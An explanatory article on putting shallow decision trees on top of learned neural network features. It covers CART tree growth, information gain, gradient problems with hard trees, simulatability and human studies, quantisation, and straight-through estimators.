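# Decision trees as interpretable heads on neural representations, and training the two together

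## Neural representations, classifier heads and decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. A neural network uses many layers of arithmetic, with numerical settings called weights, often millions of them, that a computer adjusts on training examples. Networks classify images much better than trees do, but nobody can follow their arithmetic by hand, whereas a small tree fits on half a page. Researchers have tried to combine the two since about 1990, according to a survey of these hybrids by Li, Song and colleagues (2022). In one family of hybrids, the network turns an image into a list of learned features, and a small tree uses that list to pick the class.

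### The network: extractor and head

Most image classifiers have two parts. A feature extractor, F, turns an image x into a list of numbers, F(x), and a head, G, turns that list into a probability for each class. *DD-CAM* (2026), a paper on explaining vision models, treats this layout as common to both main kinds of image network, convolutional networks and vision transformers. The list F(x) is the representation of the image, and each number in it is a feature. As MIT's *Representation Learning* explains, the network's weights stay fixed once training ends, while the feature values change with every image.

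Each layer of a deep network produces a representation, so the boundary between the extractor and the head is "a modelling choice", as ESIEE's *Representation Learning* puts it. For tree heads, the relevant layer is the one whose output goes to the classifier. In *Weakly Supervised Recovery of Semantic Attributes*, Ali, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2021) built their extractor on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, and tried representations of 128, 256 and 512 features. Their neural head had two layers.

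The simplest head has one layer. It scores each class with a weighted sum of all the features, so each feature contributes separately. With 512 features and 200 bird species, even this head has 102,400 weights. A head with several layers also lets features interact, so the effect of one depends on the values of others.

Training needs a measure of error, or loss. The usual one for classification is cross-entropy. If u is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the k classes, and v is the list it should have given, then

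ℓ(u, v) = −(v₁ log u₁ + v₂ log u₂ + … + vₖ log uₖ).

With an ordinary label, v has a 1 for the true class and 0 everywhere else, and the loss simplifies to minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The formula also works when v is a probability distribution, such as the output of another model, which is how a network can learn to imitate a tree.

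Gradient descent then lowers the loss. It uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Backpropagation computes these derivatives, starting at the output and working back through G into F. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples. The extractor and head therefore learn together, and the features adapt to suit the head. When the head can add up hundreds of features, training does not specifically reward a feature for being informative on its own.

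### The tree: tests, leaves and depth

A tree starts from a single node, the root. Each inner node holds a test with two outcomes, and each outcome leads to another node. Every path ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. MIT's *Non-parametric methods* (2024) reproduces a tree that Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984 for sorting hospital patients by risk. If a patient's lowest systolic blood pressure over 24 hours was under 91, the tree predicts high risk. Otherwise it tests the patient's age and predicts low risk for anyone under 65. For older patients, it tests for sinus tachycardia (a fast heartbeat) and predicts high risk if it is present and low risk if it is absent. The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests on any path, so this tree has depth three.

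A leaf usually holds a probability for each class rather than a single predicted class. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, each probability is the fraction of the leaf's training examples that belong to that class, according to its *Decision Trees* documentation.

Researchers often call the test at a node a stump. Strictly, a decision stump is a whole tree with only one test, and Wayne Iba and Pat Langley coined the name for such trees in 1992. Ali and colleagues use "simple binary decision stumps" to mean the tests inside a larger tree. Below, "stump" likewise means one yes-or-no test on one feature.

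MIT advises against giving the tree the image itself. Trees suit inputs whose features are informative individually or in small groups, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, and the brightness of one pixel carries almost no useful information. A learned representation is a far better input because each feature can respond to a texture, a shape or part of an object wherever it appears. It may still be inadequate, since the network was not trained to concentrate the relevant information in single features. One remedy is to round each feature to a few levels (quantisation).

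### How CART grows a tree

The standard way to build a tree is CART, short for classification and regression trees. It starts with all the training examples at the root, tries splitting them on every feature at every useful threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the classes least mixed on the two sides. It then repeats this within each resulting group until the group contains a single class, becomes too small to divide, or reaches the maximum depth. With 10,000 images and 512 features, there can be about five million candidate splits at the root alone.

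One common measure of how mixed a group is comes from information theory. If a share pₖ of the group belongs to class k, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

counted in bits. A group with only one class has entropy 0, and an even mixture of two classes has entropy 1. The information gain of a test is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the two groups after it, weighted by their sizes.

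Suppose eight images reach a node, four of class A and four of class B, so the entropy is 1 bit. A feature is present in all four A images and one B image. Testing for it puts five images on the yes side, four of them A, with an entropy of −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.722 bits. The three images on the no side are all B, so their entropy is 0. The weighted average is 5/8 × 0.722 + 3/8 × 0 = 0.451 bits, and the gain is 1 − 0.451 = 0.549 bits. If the tree stops there, its yes leaf gives A a probability of 0.8, and its no leaf gives B a probability of 1. A second test on the yes side, using a feature that distinguishes the B image from the four A images, would fully separate the classes at depth two.

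CART uses such numbers only to rank candidate splits. *Non-parametric methods*, a University of Washington lecture by Jaques, compares two splits for a spam filter trained on equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails. Splitting on the phrase "Limited offer" leaves two groups that are each two-thirds one class. Each has an entropy of 0.918 bits, so the gain is only 0.082. Splitting on "Special Promotion" gives one group that is all spam and another that is one-quarter spam, with entropies of 0 and 0.811. The pure group must then hold a third of the emails, so the gain is about 0.459, and CART would choose this split.

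Entropy also links the tree to the network's loss, which is cross-entropy. The scikit-learn documentation shows that the average entropy of a tree's leaves, weighted by the number of examples in each, equals the tree's average cross-entropy on its training labels. The 0.451 bits left in the eight-image example are therefore also the mean loss of that one-test tree. Training a network by gradient descent and growing a tree by information gain both lower cross-entropy, but they search in different ways.

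CART's search is greedy, meaning that it picks the best test available at each step and never revises it. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, which in practice rules out an exact search for all but small cases, but a greedy search can miss better trees. For example, if a class depends on whether exactly one of two features is present, neither feature alone yields any gain, although two levels of tests would classify every case correctly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives a less artificial example, in which heart scans are used to predict whether patients survive the year after a heart attack. CART first tests a score for the motion of the heart wall, because that is the best single test. A clearly more accurate tree uses different thresholds for that score depending on whether there is fluid around the heart, but CART can't reach that tree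 after its first choice.

Trees grown this way also tend to overfit the training data, so practitioners prune them afterwards or cap their depth. A small change in the training examples can produce a very different tree. This instability matters when someone repeatedly refits a tree while its input features are still changing.

### Single-feature, oblique, hard and soft

All the trees so far compare one feature with one threshold at each node. These single-feature trees are also called axis-aligned, because their boundaries run parallel to the axes on a plot of two features. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of several features, so its boundaries can slant. Where two classes meet along a diagonal, an oblique tree may need only one test, while a single-feature tree needs many to approximate the diagonal in steps. But an oblique test over 512 features has up to 512 weights, which makes it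 hard to interpret for much the same reason as a one-layer neural head.

Trees also differ in how they route an input. A hard tree sends it down exactly one path, so an image that falls just on the wrong side of a threshold goes to the wrong branch, and no later test can correct the mistake. A soft tree sends every input down every path with a weight, perhaps 0.7 to one side of a test and 0.3 to the other, and averages the leaves' predictions by weight. An image near a threshold then gets a mixed prediction, and small changes in its features change the output smoothly. However, the prediction is harder to interpret because it no longer rests on one short list of tests. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) argues that soft routing often gives up the exact symbolic structure that made the tree attractive.

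### Why a hard tree gives no useful gradient

Even if hard single-feature trees are the easiest to read, gradient descent cannot train F together with such a tree on top of it, as the eight-image tree shows. Suppose its one test is whether a feature exceeds 0.5. An image with a value of 0.62 lands in the yes leaf, and the tree gives class A a probability of 0.8. If a small change to the weights of F moves the value to 0.63 or 0.60, the probability is still 0.8. The loss does not change, so its derivative with respect to the feature is zero, and backpropagation passes a zero to every weight in F. The output changes only when the value crosses 0.5, where it jumps between 0 and 0.8 and has no derivative.

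UC Berkeley's lecture slides *softmax regression* describe the same problem with a loss that counts mistakes. The gradient of such a loss is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Ordinary networks avoid this by using cross-entropy instead. Changing the loss does not help with a decision tree, because the flat regions are in the tree's output, before any loss is applied.

The loss is also flat as the threshold moves. Marton points out that choosing which feature to test is even harder because the choice is discrete. There is no small step from testing feature 17 to testing feature 212. The loss has a usable derivative only with respect to the probabilities in the leaves. Adjusting them can improve the tree's predictions a little, but it cannot change the tests or improve the features F produces.

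### Four ways to couple a tree and a network

Putting a hard tree on a learned representation requires working around the missing gradient. The four main ways to do this differ in how much the tree influences the network.

The loosest way to combine the two is to fit the tree after training the network. One trains the network as usual, freezes it, and runs CART on its features, with either the true labels or the network's own predictions as the target. Because the network is frozen, no gradient has to pass through the tree. However, the tree can't influence the features, which F learned for a different head. If the tree is meant to explain the network, the relevant measure is agreement, the share of inputs on which the two predict the same class.

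A tighter coupling penalises the network during training if it takes a large tree to reproduce its predictions. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) trains a tree to reproduce the network's current predictions and uses the tree's average path length, the mean number of tests it applies to an input, as the penalty. For the eight images above, with the second test added, five images take two tests and three take one, so the average path length is 1.625. The tree tests the network's inputs rather than its representation, and it influences the network only through this penalty.

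Two-head training places the tree beside the neural head, on the same representation. Ali and colleagues update F and G by gradient descent on two cross-entropy terms, one towards the true labels and one towards the tree's probabilities. After each pass through the data, CART builds a new tree from scratch to imitate G. The tree's output serves only as a target for G, so all the gradients run through the neural head and it doesn't matter that this output is piecewise constant. The tree still influences F indirectly, through the second cross-entropy term.

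The tightest coupling trains the tree itself by gradient descent. The tree can be soft, or it can be hard, with substitutes for its derivatives, which are useless for training. *GradTree* (2023) trains a hard tree with a straight-through estimator, which applies each hard choice when computing a prediction but ignores it when computing gradients. Such a tree can be the only head, so that its errors train F directly. However, the straight-through gradients belong to a slightly different function from the one that makes the predictions, as *GradTree* acknowledges.

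## Why a shallow tree is considered transparent

Anyone with a patient's chart can work through the hospital tree from the previous section by hand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls this property simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. The one-layer neural head described earlier has 102,400 weights, which is too many for a person to do this.

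The path is also a short rule. The tree predicts low risk for an older patient because the patient's blood pressure did not fall too low, their age is above the tree's threshold, and they do not have tachycardia. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) describe how a clinician can change an input to see whether the prediction changes, compare each step with medical knowledge, and consider outside influences such as bias in the data. A list of the most important features would not be enough, because it leaves out how those features produce a prediction.

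If the tree is small, a reader can also inspect the whole model before anyone uses it. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. In the training data, patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Using the model to decide who needed urgent care would have put these patients in danger. If a small tree had learned this pattern through a test for asthma, a doctor reading the tree could have found the branch.

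Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, graded decision trees "A+" on interpretability, as Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva recall in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020). Lipton, however, does not accept that a model is transparent just because it is a tree. The argument for transparency holds only if the tree is small and the reader understands each feature it tests.

Lipton concedes that a "reasonable" time is subjective, but the limits of human patience and memory restrict how much people can disagree about it. A deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers still use this definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

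The requirement that features mean something comes from Lipton's criterion of decomposability, which says that every input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation. A node that tests for diastolic blood pressure over 150 meets this standard, but a node that tests an anonymous feature does not, and the features of a neural representation start out anonymous. A person can easily check whether feature 212 exceeds 0.5 and still have no idea why that indicates the bird in the picture is a wren. Even a feature that looks meaningful may not respond to what it appears to, which is a question of faithfulness.

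### How small a tree can be

The number of classes sets a minimum size for the tree, however good the features are. Each leaf predicts one class, so a tree that can predict K classes needs at least K leaves. Every test replaces one leaf with two, so K leaves require K − 1 tests in total. A tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves, so the depth must be at least log₂ K, rounded up. Twelve classes need a depth of at least 4, and two hundred need at least 8.

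Similarly, if a tree makes no errors, its average path length is at least the entropy of the class distribution. Roughly, this is because each yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, and the answers along a path must together supply enough bits to identify the class.

The proof is short. Suppose a share q of the inputs reaches a given leaf, and that leaf lies d tests below the root. The average path length L is the sum of q × d over all leaves. Now imagine walking down the tree and tossing a fair coin at every node. The chance of arriving at a leaf d steps down is 2⁻ᵈ, and these chances add up to 1 over all leaves, so they form a probability distribution. The cross-entropy between the real shares q and these coin-toss chances, in bits, is

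−Σ q log₂ 2⁻ᵈ = Σ q d = L.

A distribution's cross-entropy with any other distribution is at least its own entropy, so L is at least the entropy of the leaves. In an error-free tree the leaf determines the class, so the entropy of the leaves, and therefore L, is at least the entropy of the classes.

For 200 equally common classes, the entropy is log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. No tree reaches exactly 7.64 tests, because 200 is not a power of two. The best possible arrangement has 56 leaves at depth 7 and 144 at depth 8, for an average of 7.72. The same calculation gives these minimums for other numbers of equally common classes:

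| Classes | Depth | Tests in the whole tree | Class entropy (bits) | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 4 | 11 | 3.58 | 3.67 |
| 200 | 8 | 199 | 7.64 | 7.72 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 999 | 9.97 | 9.98 |

These figures assume ideal features, whose tests split the remaining classes almost evenly at every node. A tree that CART grows on real features will usually be larger. The eight-image tree in the previous section had only two equally common classes, yet it applied an average of 1.625 tests per image, when the minimum is one.

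A tree can be smaller if it is allowed to make mistakes. Its average path length then has to be at least the entropy it removes, which is the class entropy minus the average entropy left in its leaves. The one-test version of the eight-image tree removed 0.549 bits. But stopping early limits accuracy. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves, so it can predict at most 16 of 200 bird species. If all the species are equally common, its accuracy is at most 8%.

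Uneven class frequencies can shorten the average path without making the tree any smaller. Suppose one class accounts for 90% of the images and the other 199 share the rest equally. The class entropy is then 1.23 bits. If a single test can separate the common class from the others, an error-free tree could average about 1.8 tests per image. It would still need 199 tests in total and a depth of at least 8.

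Lipton similarly distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work needed for one prediction, because a tree's number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of its paths. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, a 2023 paper on shallow trees, cites a suggested limit of five to nine items for human understanding. A single prediction of an ideal 200-class tree takes at most eight tests, so a reader could follow it, but the whole tree has 199 tests, far more than the limit. For problems with many classes, the claim that a reader can inspect the whole model is therefore much weaker than the claim that a reader can follow one path.

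A higher depth limit doesn't necessarily make a tree more accurate, either. The same paper compares CART trees limited to depth 4 with trees limited to depth 20. The deeper trees scored worse on both of the paper's accuracy measures, and their explanations were well over nine items long. However, the trees had no cost-complexity pruning, and its absence probably hurt the deeper ones more.

### Every ReLU network is also a tree

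Many neural networks can be written as trees, so the form of a tree is not enough to make a model transparent. A common type of neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, a function that keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Each neuron is therefore either on or off for a given input. Once we know which neurons are on, the rest of the calculation is a fixed weighted sum of the original inputs.

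A tiny network shows how this produces a tree. It has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons, max(0, a − b) and max(0, a + b − 1). Its output is the first neuron plus twice the second. The equivalent tree starts by testing whether a − b is positive, and then, on both branches, whether a + b − 1 is positive. Its four leaves hold formulas:

- If both sums are positive, the output is 3a + b − 2.
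- If only a − b is positive, it is a − b.
- If only a + b − 1 is positive, it is 2a + 2b − 2.
- If neither is positive, it is 0.

The tree and the network give the same output for every input. With more layers, the construction is the same, but the weights in a later test depend on which earlier neurons are on, so they differ between branches.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023), a paper on control systems, uses this kind of conversion for ReLU networks. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends it to convolutional and recurrent networks and to other activation functions made of straight segments. In their experiments, the trees matched the networks' outputs to within rounding error.

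The tree can become very large because it gets one level for each neuron, and with ReLU each level can double the number of nodes. A network with hidden layers of two and three neurons has up to 2⁵ = 32 on-off patterns. With 100 hidden neurons, the limit is about 10³⁰. Monke and colleagues' algorithm, RENTT, builds only the paths that training examples follow. If a new input produces a different pattern, the algorithm can add the missing path.

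This greatly reduces the computation needed. On three small tabular datasets, RENTT's running time grew roughly with the number of hidden neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, whereas an earlier exact algorithm's grew with about the 19th power. Extrapolating to 10,000 hidden neurons, Monke and colleagues estimate that RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, while the earlier algorithm would take around 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. Image networks may still be too large for RENTT.

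The resulting tree is still hard to read, even if it is built faster, because its tests are oblique and each can involve every input. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, one test could have about 150,000 weights. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that such trees may be too complex to understand, so they use them to calculate how important each input is. This produces the kind of feature list that Wu and colleagues consider insufficient for simulating a model. The conversion preserves everything the network does, including the complexity that made it hard to follow. A shallow single-feature tree is easier to read because it has few tests and each is simple.

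### Tests that a path does not need

Even a small tree with meaningful features can give a misleading impression of why it made a prediction. For example, a tree for the function "x₁ or x₂", where both features are binary, might test x₁ first and predict class 1 if x₁ = 1. Otherwise it tests x₂, and predicts class 1 if x₂ = 1 and class 0 if not. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the path gives the rule "if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, then class 1". But x₂ = 1 is enough for class 1, whatever the value of x₁.

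Izza and colleagues call such a path redundant. They require an explanation to be a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction and would no longer do so if any value were removed. The tree itself has no unnecessary nodes, since it needs both tests to classify all inputs correctly. The path is redundant only when used to explain a prediction.

A path in a decision tree can test every feature even when the value of one feature is enough to explain the prediction. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove this in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, using the "or" of m features. Whichever feature the tree tests first, a value of 1 ends the path and a value of 0 leaves the same problem with one feature fewer, so the longest path contains m tests. If the last feature on that path is 1 after all the others were 0, that one value is a complete explanation. Reordering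 the tests only changes which feature comes last.

Redundancy is also common in practice. The 2020 paper examined trees from two learning programs, ITI and Interpretable AI, with the latter limited to depth 6. On average, 46.9% of the paths in the ITI trees and 32.1% of those in the Interpretable AI trees were redundant. These paths covered 37.7% and 20.1% of all possible inputs, respectively, and 98% in the worst case. Algorithms that search for the best possible small tree also produce redundant paths. In the published examples that the 2022 paper analyses, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One path tested five features when two were sufficient.

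Some tree heads have exactly one leaf for each class, and in these no path tests a feature it does not need. If an input follows a path and we change only one tested feature, so that the input fails that test, it reaches a different leaf and therefore a different class. This shows that the prediction depended on the feature's original value.

The 2020 results fit this reasoning. On a two-class chess dataset, about 80% of the paths were redundant in the trees built by both ITI and Interpretable AI. On a 26-class letter-recognition dataset, 6% were redundant for ITI and 1% for Interpretable AI. A 200-class tree with close to the minimum of 200 leaves should therefore have few redundant paths, but there is no such reason to expect few in a tree that spreads each species over several leaves.

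To remove the unnecessary conditions, the algorithm takes the features on a path one at a time and allows each to have any value. If the remaining conditions still rule out every path to a different class, the algorithm drops the feature. Otherwise it keeps it. This is fast, taking an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI.

Someone who wants to reproduce the calculation needs the full path, because the tree tests x₁ before x₂, but the shortened rule is more useful to a doctor who wants to know which symptoms justify a diagnosis. Redundant tests therefore weaken only the claim that a path is the shortest reason for a prediction, and the tree remains just as simulatable.

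### How well people read trees

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a small user study of whether a tree is easier to use than the alternatives. Participants used a tree, a list of rules or a simplified neural network as a decision aid. They rated the tree and the list as significantly more usable and interpretable than the network, and completed five tasks faster with them. After seeing the full network, participants consistently said they would have given up if they had had to use it.

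A tree's advantage over text is less clear than its advantage over a neural network. In the 2021 study *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees*, 231 online participants predicted the decisions of an automated agent from a tree, a program or a written description. Overall, they gave more correct answers with a tree than with text, but participants with little experience of computer science scored significantly better with one of the text versions than with the tree.

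Interviews in *EUCA*, a 2021 study of explanations for lay users, help to explain this difference. One participant called the tree "the most logical one", but even a tree with two features and two layers caused difficulties. One person found a tree hard to explain to family members because it isn't in natural language, and another thought the diagram looked like a program. A third wanted the interface to mark the branch that applied to the case at hand, which would be easy to add to any tree head.

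These comparisons show that trees can help, but a direct test of simulatability would measure how often readers reach the right prediction. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) come close to such a test in *Editable XAI*. They recruited 43 people through a university mailing list and trained neural networks to predict income, house prices and heart disease from four or five familiar attributes, such as age and living area. They approximated each network with a decision tree of at most four levels and 16 leaves.

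Fifteen of the participants could read the tree but not edit it. For 20 cases in each of the three tasks, they guessed the network's prediction, first without the tree and then with the tree in front of them. They then saw the correct answer. The percentages below show how often their guesses matched the network, next to the agreement between the tree and the network across the study:

| Task | Without the tree | With the tree | Tree and network agree |
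|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% | 77.1% | 97.5% |
| House price | 61.6% | 61.9% | 96.8% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% | 74.4% | 96.5% |

A reader who followed the tree perfectly would have matched the network about 97% of the time. The participants fell roughly 20 to 35 percentage points short, and for house prices the tree hardly helped. Depth 4 is well within the suggested limit of five to nine items, so path length alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

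The study's design probably explains part of this. Before each task, participants learned guideline rules from a different part of the data, which Chen and colleagues had chosen so that the rules would conflict with the network. Some people may have read the tree correctly but trusted the guidelines or their own judgement instead. One participant objected that a house with more bedrooms ended up with a low price, "when logically it should be high". That person had evidently understood the branch but didn't believe it. A score based on guesses doesn't distinguish people who can't follow a model from those who follow it but reject its reasoning.

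Two other groups could write and edit the rules, one of them with automated suggestions. When they could see the rules, their predictions matched the network's in 87.5% to 93.9% of cases. But they had helped write the rules that the networks were built around, so their higher scores don't show how well people read an unfamiliar tree. The study also kept the same limits on depth and leaves throughout, so it cannot separate the effect of tree size from that of the conflicting rules. Participants only made predictions, so the results don't show whether people would do better at other tasks, such as finding a mistake in the tree.

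Decision trees for image classifiers seem to become hard for people to use with only a few classes. In a study from the 2022 paper *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, people used trees built on 15 visual concepts extracted from a convolutional network. A pilot test suggested participants would find the task easy with fewer than four classes and quite challenging with more than four, so the main study used four.

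## Turning activations into features that one test can use

A tree that tests one feature at a time needs features that are individually informative, but ordinary training doesn't optimize for this. Suppose a one-layer head computes class scores Wz from a representation z with weights W. If we replace z with Az, where A is any invertible matrix, a head with weights WA⁻¹ gives the same scores, because WA⁻¹Az = Wz. The cross-entropy is therefore also the same, so minimizing it doesn't favor the original features over a version that blends all 512 of them. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, doesn't favor them over a rotated version either, because a rotation leaves that sum unchanged. A ReLU at the end of the extractor rules out some mixtures because it acts on each feature separately, but it doesn't reward a feature for separating classes on its own.

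### What a rotation does to a tree

Suppose a representation has two features, z₁ and z₂, spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, and a point belongs to class A if z₁ + z₂ is positive. The best stump tests whether z₁ is above 0 (testing z₂ works equally well). If z₁ is 0.4, the stump predicts class A, which is correct whenever z₂ exceeds −0.4, or 70% of the time. In general, the stump is right with probability (1 + |z₁|)/2, which averages 75% over the square.

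With a second level, the tree can test z₂ against −0.5 when z₁ is positive and against 0.5 when z₁ is negative, which raises the accuracy to 87.5%. More levels can cut z₁ into narrower strips, each with its own threshold for z₂, and each extra level halves the error. The tree needs six levels and 63 tests to exceed 99% accuracy this way.

If we rotate the features by 45 degrees, one of the new features is u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and the single stump u > 0 classifies every point correctly. A one-layer neural head computes the same function from either set of features, with weights of 1 and 1 on the old ones or √2 and 0 on the new ones, so it makes no errors in either case.

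The gap widens as the class depends on more features. If the class is determined by the sign of the sum of 512 independent, normally distributed features, the best stump is right only 51.4% of the time, while the one-layer head is still always right.

In *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees*, Good, Kovach and colleagues (2023) trace much of the trouble with decision trees to this sensitivity. They point out that a better search would not remove it, since even a perfect tree-learning algorithm may need an arbitrarily large tree of single-feature tests for simple data. However, stretching or bending one feature makes no difference if the order of its values stays the same, because trees use only that order.

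To test the remedy, Good and colleagues learned weighted sums of the input measurements together with a tree that tests those sums. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 measurements, ordinary trees averaged 13 tests and 93.5% accuracy, while trees on the learned features averaged 1.3 tests and 97.2%. On a heart-disease dataset, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 81.2%, but the trees grew from an average of 13.9 tests to 19.4. The tests are also oblique, meaning each can combine several measurements, so some of the complexity has moved from the tree into its features.

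In an image classifier, the extractor already computes weighted sums, so its last layer could include the right rotation without extra computation. The difficulty is learning that rotation during training.

### Rounding activations to a few levels

Quantisation makes mixed features less useful to the neural head as well. Ali and colleagues use a uniform quantiser, which rounds each activation to one of 2ʳ evenly spaced levels, where r is the number of bits. Take r = 2, which gives the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, and suppose the activations run from −0.6 to 2.4. The quantiser works as follows:

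1. It finds the smallest and largest activations, here −0.6 and 2.4.
2. It divides this range by the number of steps between levels, 2ʳ − 1, to get the scale s. Here s = 3/3 = 1.
3. It divides minus the smallest activation by s, clips the result to lie between 0 and 2ʳ − 1, and rounds it. This gives the offset, which is 0.6 rounded to 1.
4. It divides each activation by s and adds the offset.
5. It clips each result to between 0 and 2ʳ − 1 and rounds it to the nearest level.

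An activation of 0.3 becomes 1.3, then level 1, and an activation of 1.7 becomes 2.7, then level 3. The largest activation, 2.4, becomes 3.4, which the quantiser clips to 3. All the activations share one range, so one very large value widens every step and can reduce moderate values of other features to the lowest level.

The square from the previous example shows why rounding discourages mixing. With one bit each, z₁ and z₂ identify only which quarter of the square a point is in. Two of the quarters contain a single class, but the diagonal boundary cuts the other two in half, so no head of any kind can exceed 75% accuracy. With the rotated feature u, one bit is enough for 100%. The neural head can therefore reach a lower loss with u, so gradient descent on that loss favours the rotated feature.

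This pressure weakens as r grows. The last column below gives the best accuracy that any head can reach on z₁ and z₂ after rounding, assuming levels of equal width:

| Bits | Levels | Thresholds per feature | Possible tests on 512 features | Best accuracy on the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 512 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1,536 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 3,584 | 93.8% |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 7,680 | 96.9% |

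With hundreds of features, training puts even less pressure on the network to encode a distinction in a single feature, because the network can spread it over many rounded features that the neural head adds up. Rounding makes single-feature tests more likely to work but doesn't guarantee it.

Fewer bits also make a test easier to name. At one bit, a stump tests whether a feature is on, and a reader can look at the images where it is on and perhaps call it "has a striped wing". At four bits, a stump might test whether a feature has reached level 11 of 15, and the reader must work out both what the feature measures and what changes between levels 10 and 11. The tree can also test the same four-bit feature again further down the path with a different threshold, which is unnecessary for a one-bit feature because one test determines its value.

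Ali and colleagues tried one to four bits and kept whichever setting gave the best validation accuracy. They kept one bit for a dataset of 12 object classes and four bits for a dataset of 200 bird species. This criterion does not favour features that people can name.

The comparison of learned features with human attributes uses exact levels instead of thresholds. Each level of a feature gets two yes-or-no indicators, one for being at that level and one for not being at it, so 512 four-bit features become 16,384 indicators. An attribute can therefore match "exactly level 11", even though a stump can only test for "level 11 or above". More bits produce more indicators, which makes chance matches more likely, so scores at different bit widths are not strictly comparable.

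### Passing gradients through the rounding

Like a hard tree, rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The straight-through estimator works around this by changing only the backward pass. The network still rounds on the forward pass, but backpropagation treats rounding as if it returned its input unchanged, with a derivative of 1. Clipping keeps its true derivative, which is 1 inside the range and 0 outside.

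If we treat the scale and offset as fixed, the estimated derivative of a level with respect to its activation is 1/s inside the range and 0 outside. In the two-bit example, s is 1, so the estimate is 1 for the activations 0.3 and 1.7, and 0 for 2.4 because the quantiser clipped it.

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They call the estimator clearly biased. Its estimate has the right sign through a single layer of neurons but may have the wrong sign through several.

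As an example of this bias, suppose a one-bit feature q is 1 when its activation a is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the loss is (q − 0.4)². The loss is 0.16 when the feature is off and 0.36 when it is on, so the feature should stay off. The true derivative with respect to a is zero almost everywhere. The estimator replaces it with 2(q − 0.4), which is −0.8 when the feature is off and 1.2 when it is on, so gradient descent raises a when it is below the threshold and lowers it when it is above.

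The activation starts at 0.45 and changes in steps of 0.1 times the gradient. It moves to 0.53, 0.41, 0.49 and 0.57, then returns to 0.45 and repeats the cycle. The feature is on in two steps out of five. Its average value is therefore 0.4, which would be ideal if q could take any value between 0 and 1, but the average loss is 0.24 instead of 0.16. In effect, the estimator optimises a smoother problem than the one that determines the predictions.

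*Q-MINO* (2026), a paper on training networks with rounded weights, describes similar behaviour, in which updates push weights back and forth across rounding thresholds without changing the loss smoothly. It calls the mismatch especially harmful at two to four bits. Tree heads use equally coarse rounding, so the most easily named features may also be the hardest to train.

The choice of substitute derivative can greatly affect accuracy. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) compared three in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*. The identity version always uses 1, the ReLU version uses 1 for positive activations and 0 for negative ones, and the clipped version uses 1 only within the range of the levels. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With four-bit activations, accuracy was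 54.2% with the identity version, 86.6% with ReLU and 91.2% with clipping. With two-bit activations, it was 46.5%, 48.1% and 88.4%, respectively.

The identity version could also undo good training. When Yin and colleagues started it from the weights that the other two versions had reached, with a very small step size, the loss rose substantially within 20 passes through the data. To explain this, they prove that in a simple two-layer network, the identity version's estimated gradient does not shrink to zero near certain minima, so training can't converge there. For the same network, the ReLU and clipped versions lower the expected loss if the steps are small enough.

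Ali and colleagues' quantiser is closest to the clipped version because it passes no gradient to values outside the range. It also rounds only the representation, whereas Yin and colleagues rounded activations throughout the network. Both choices should limit the damage from the bias, but neither removes it.

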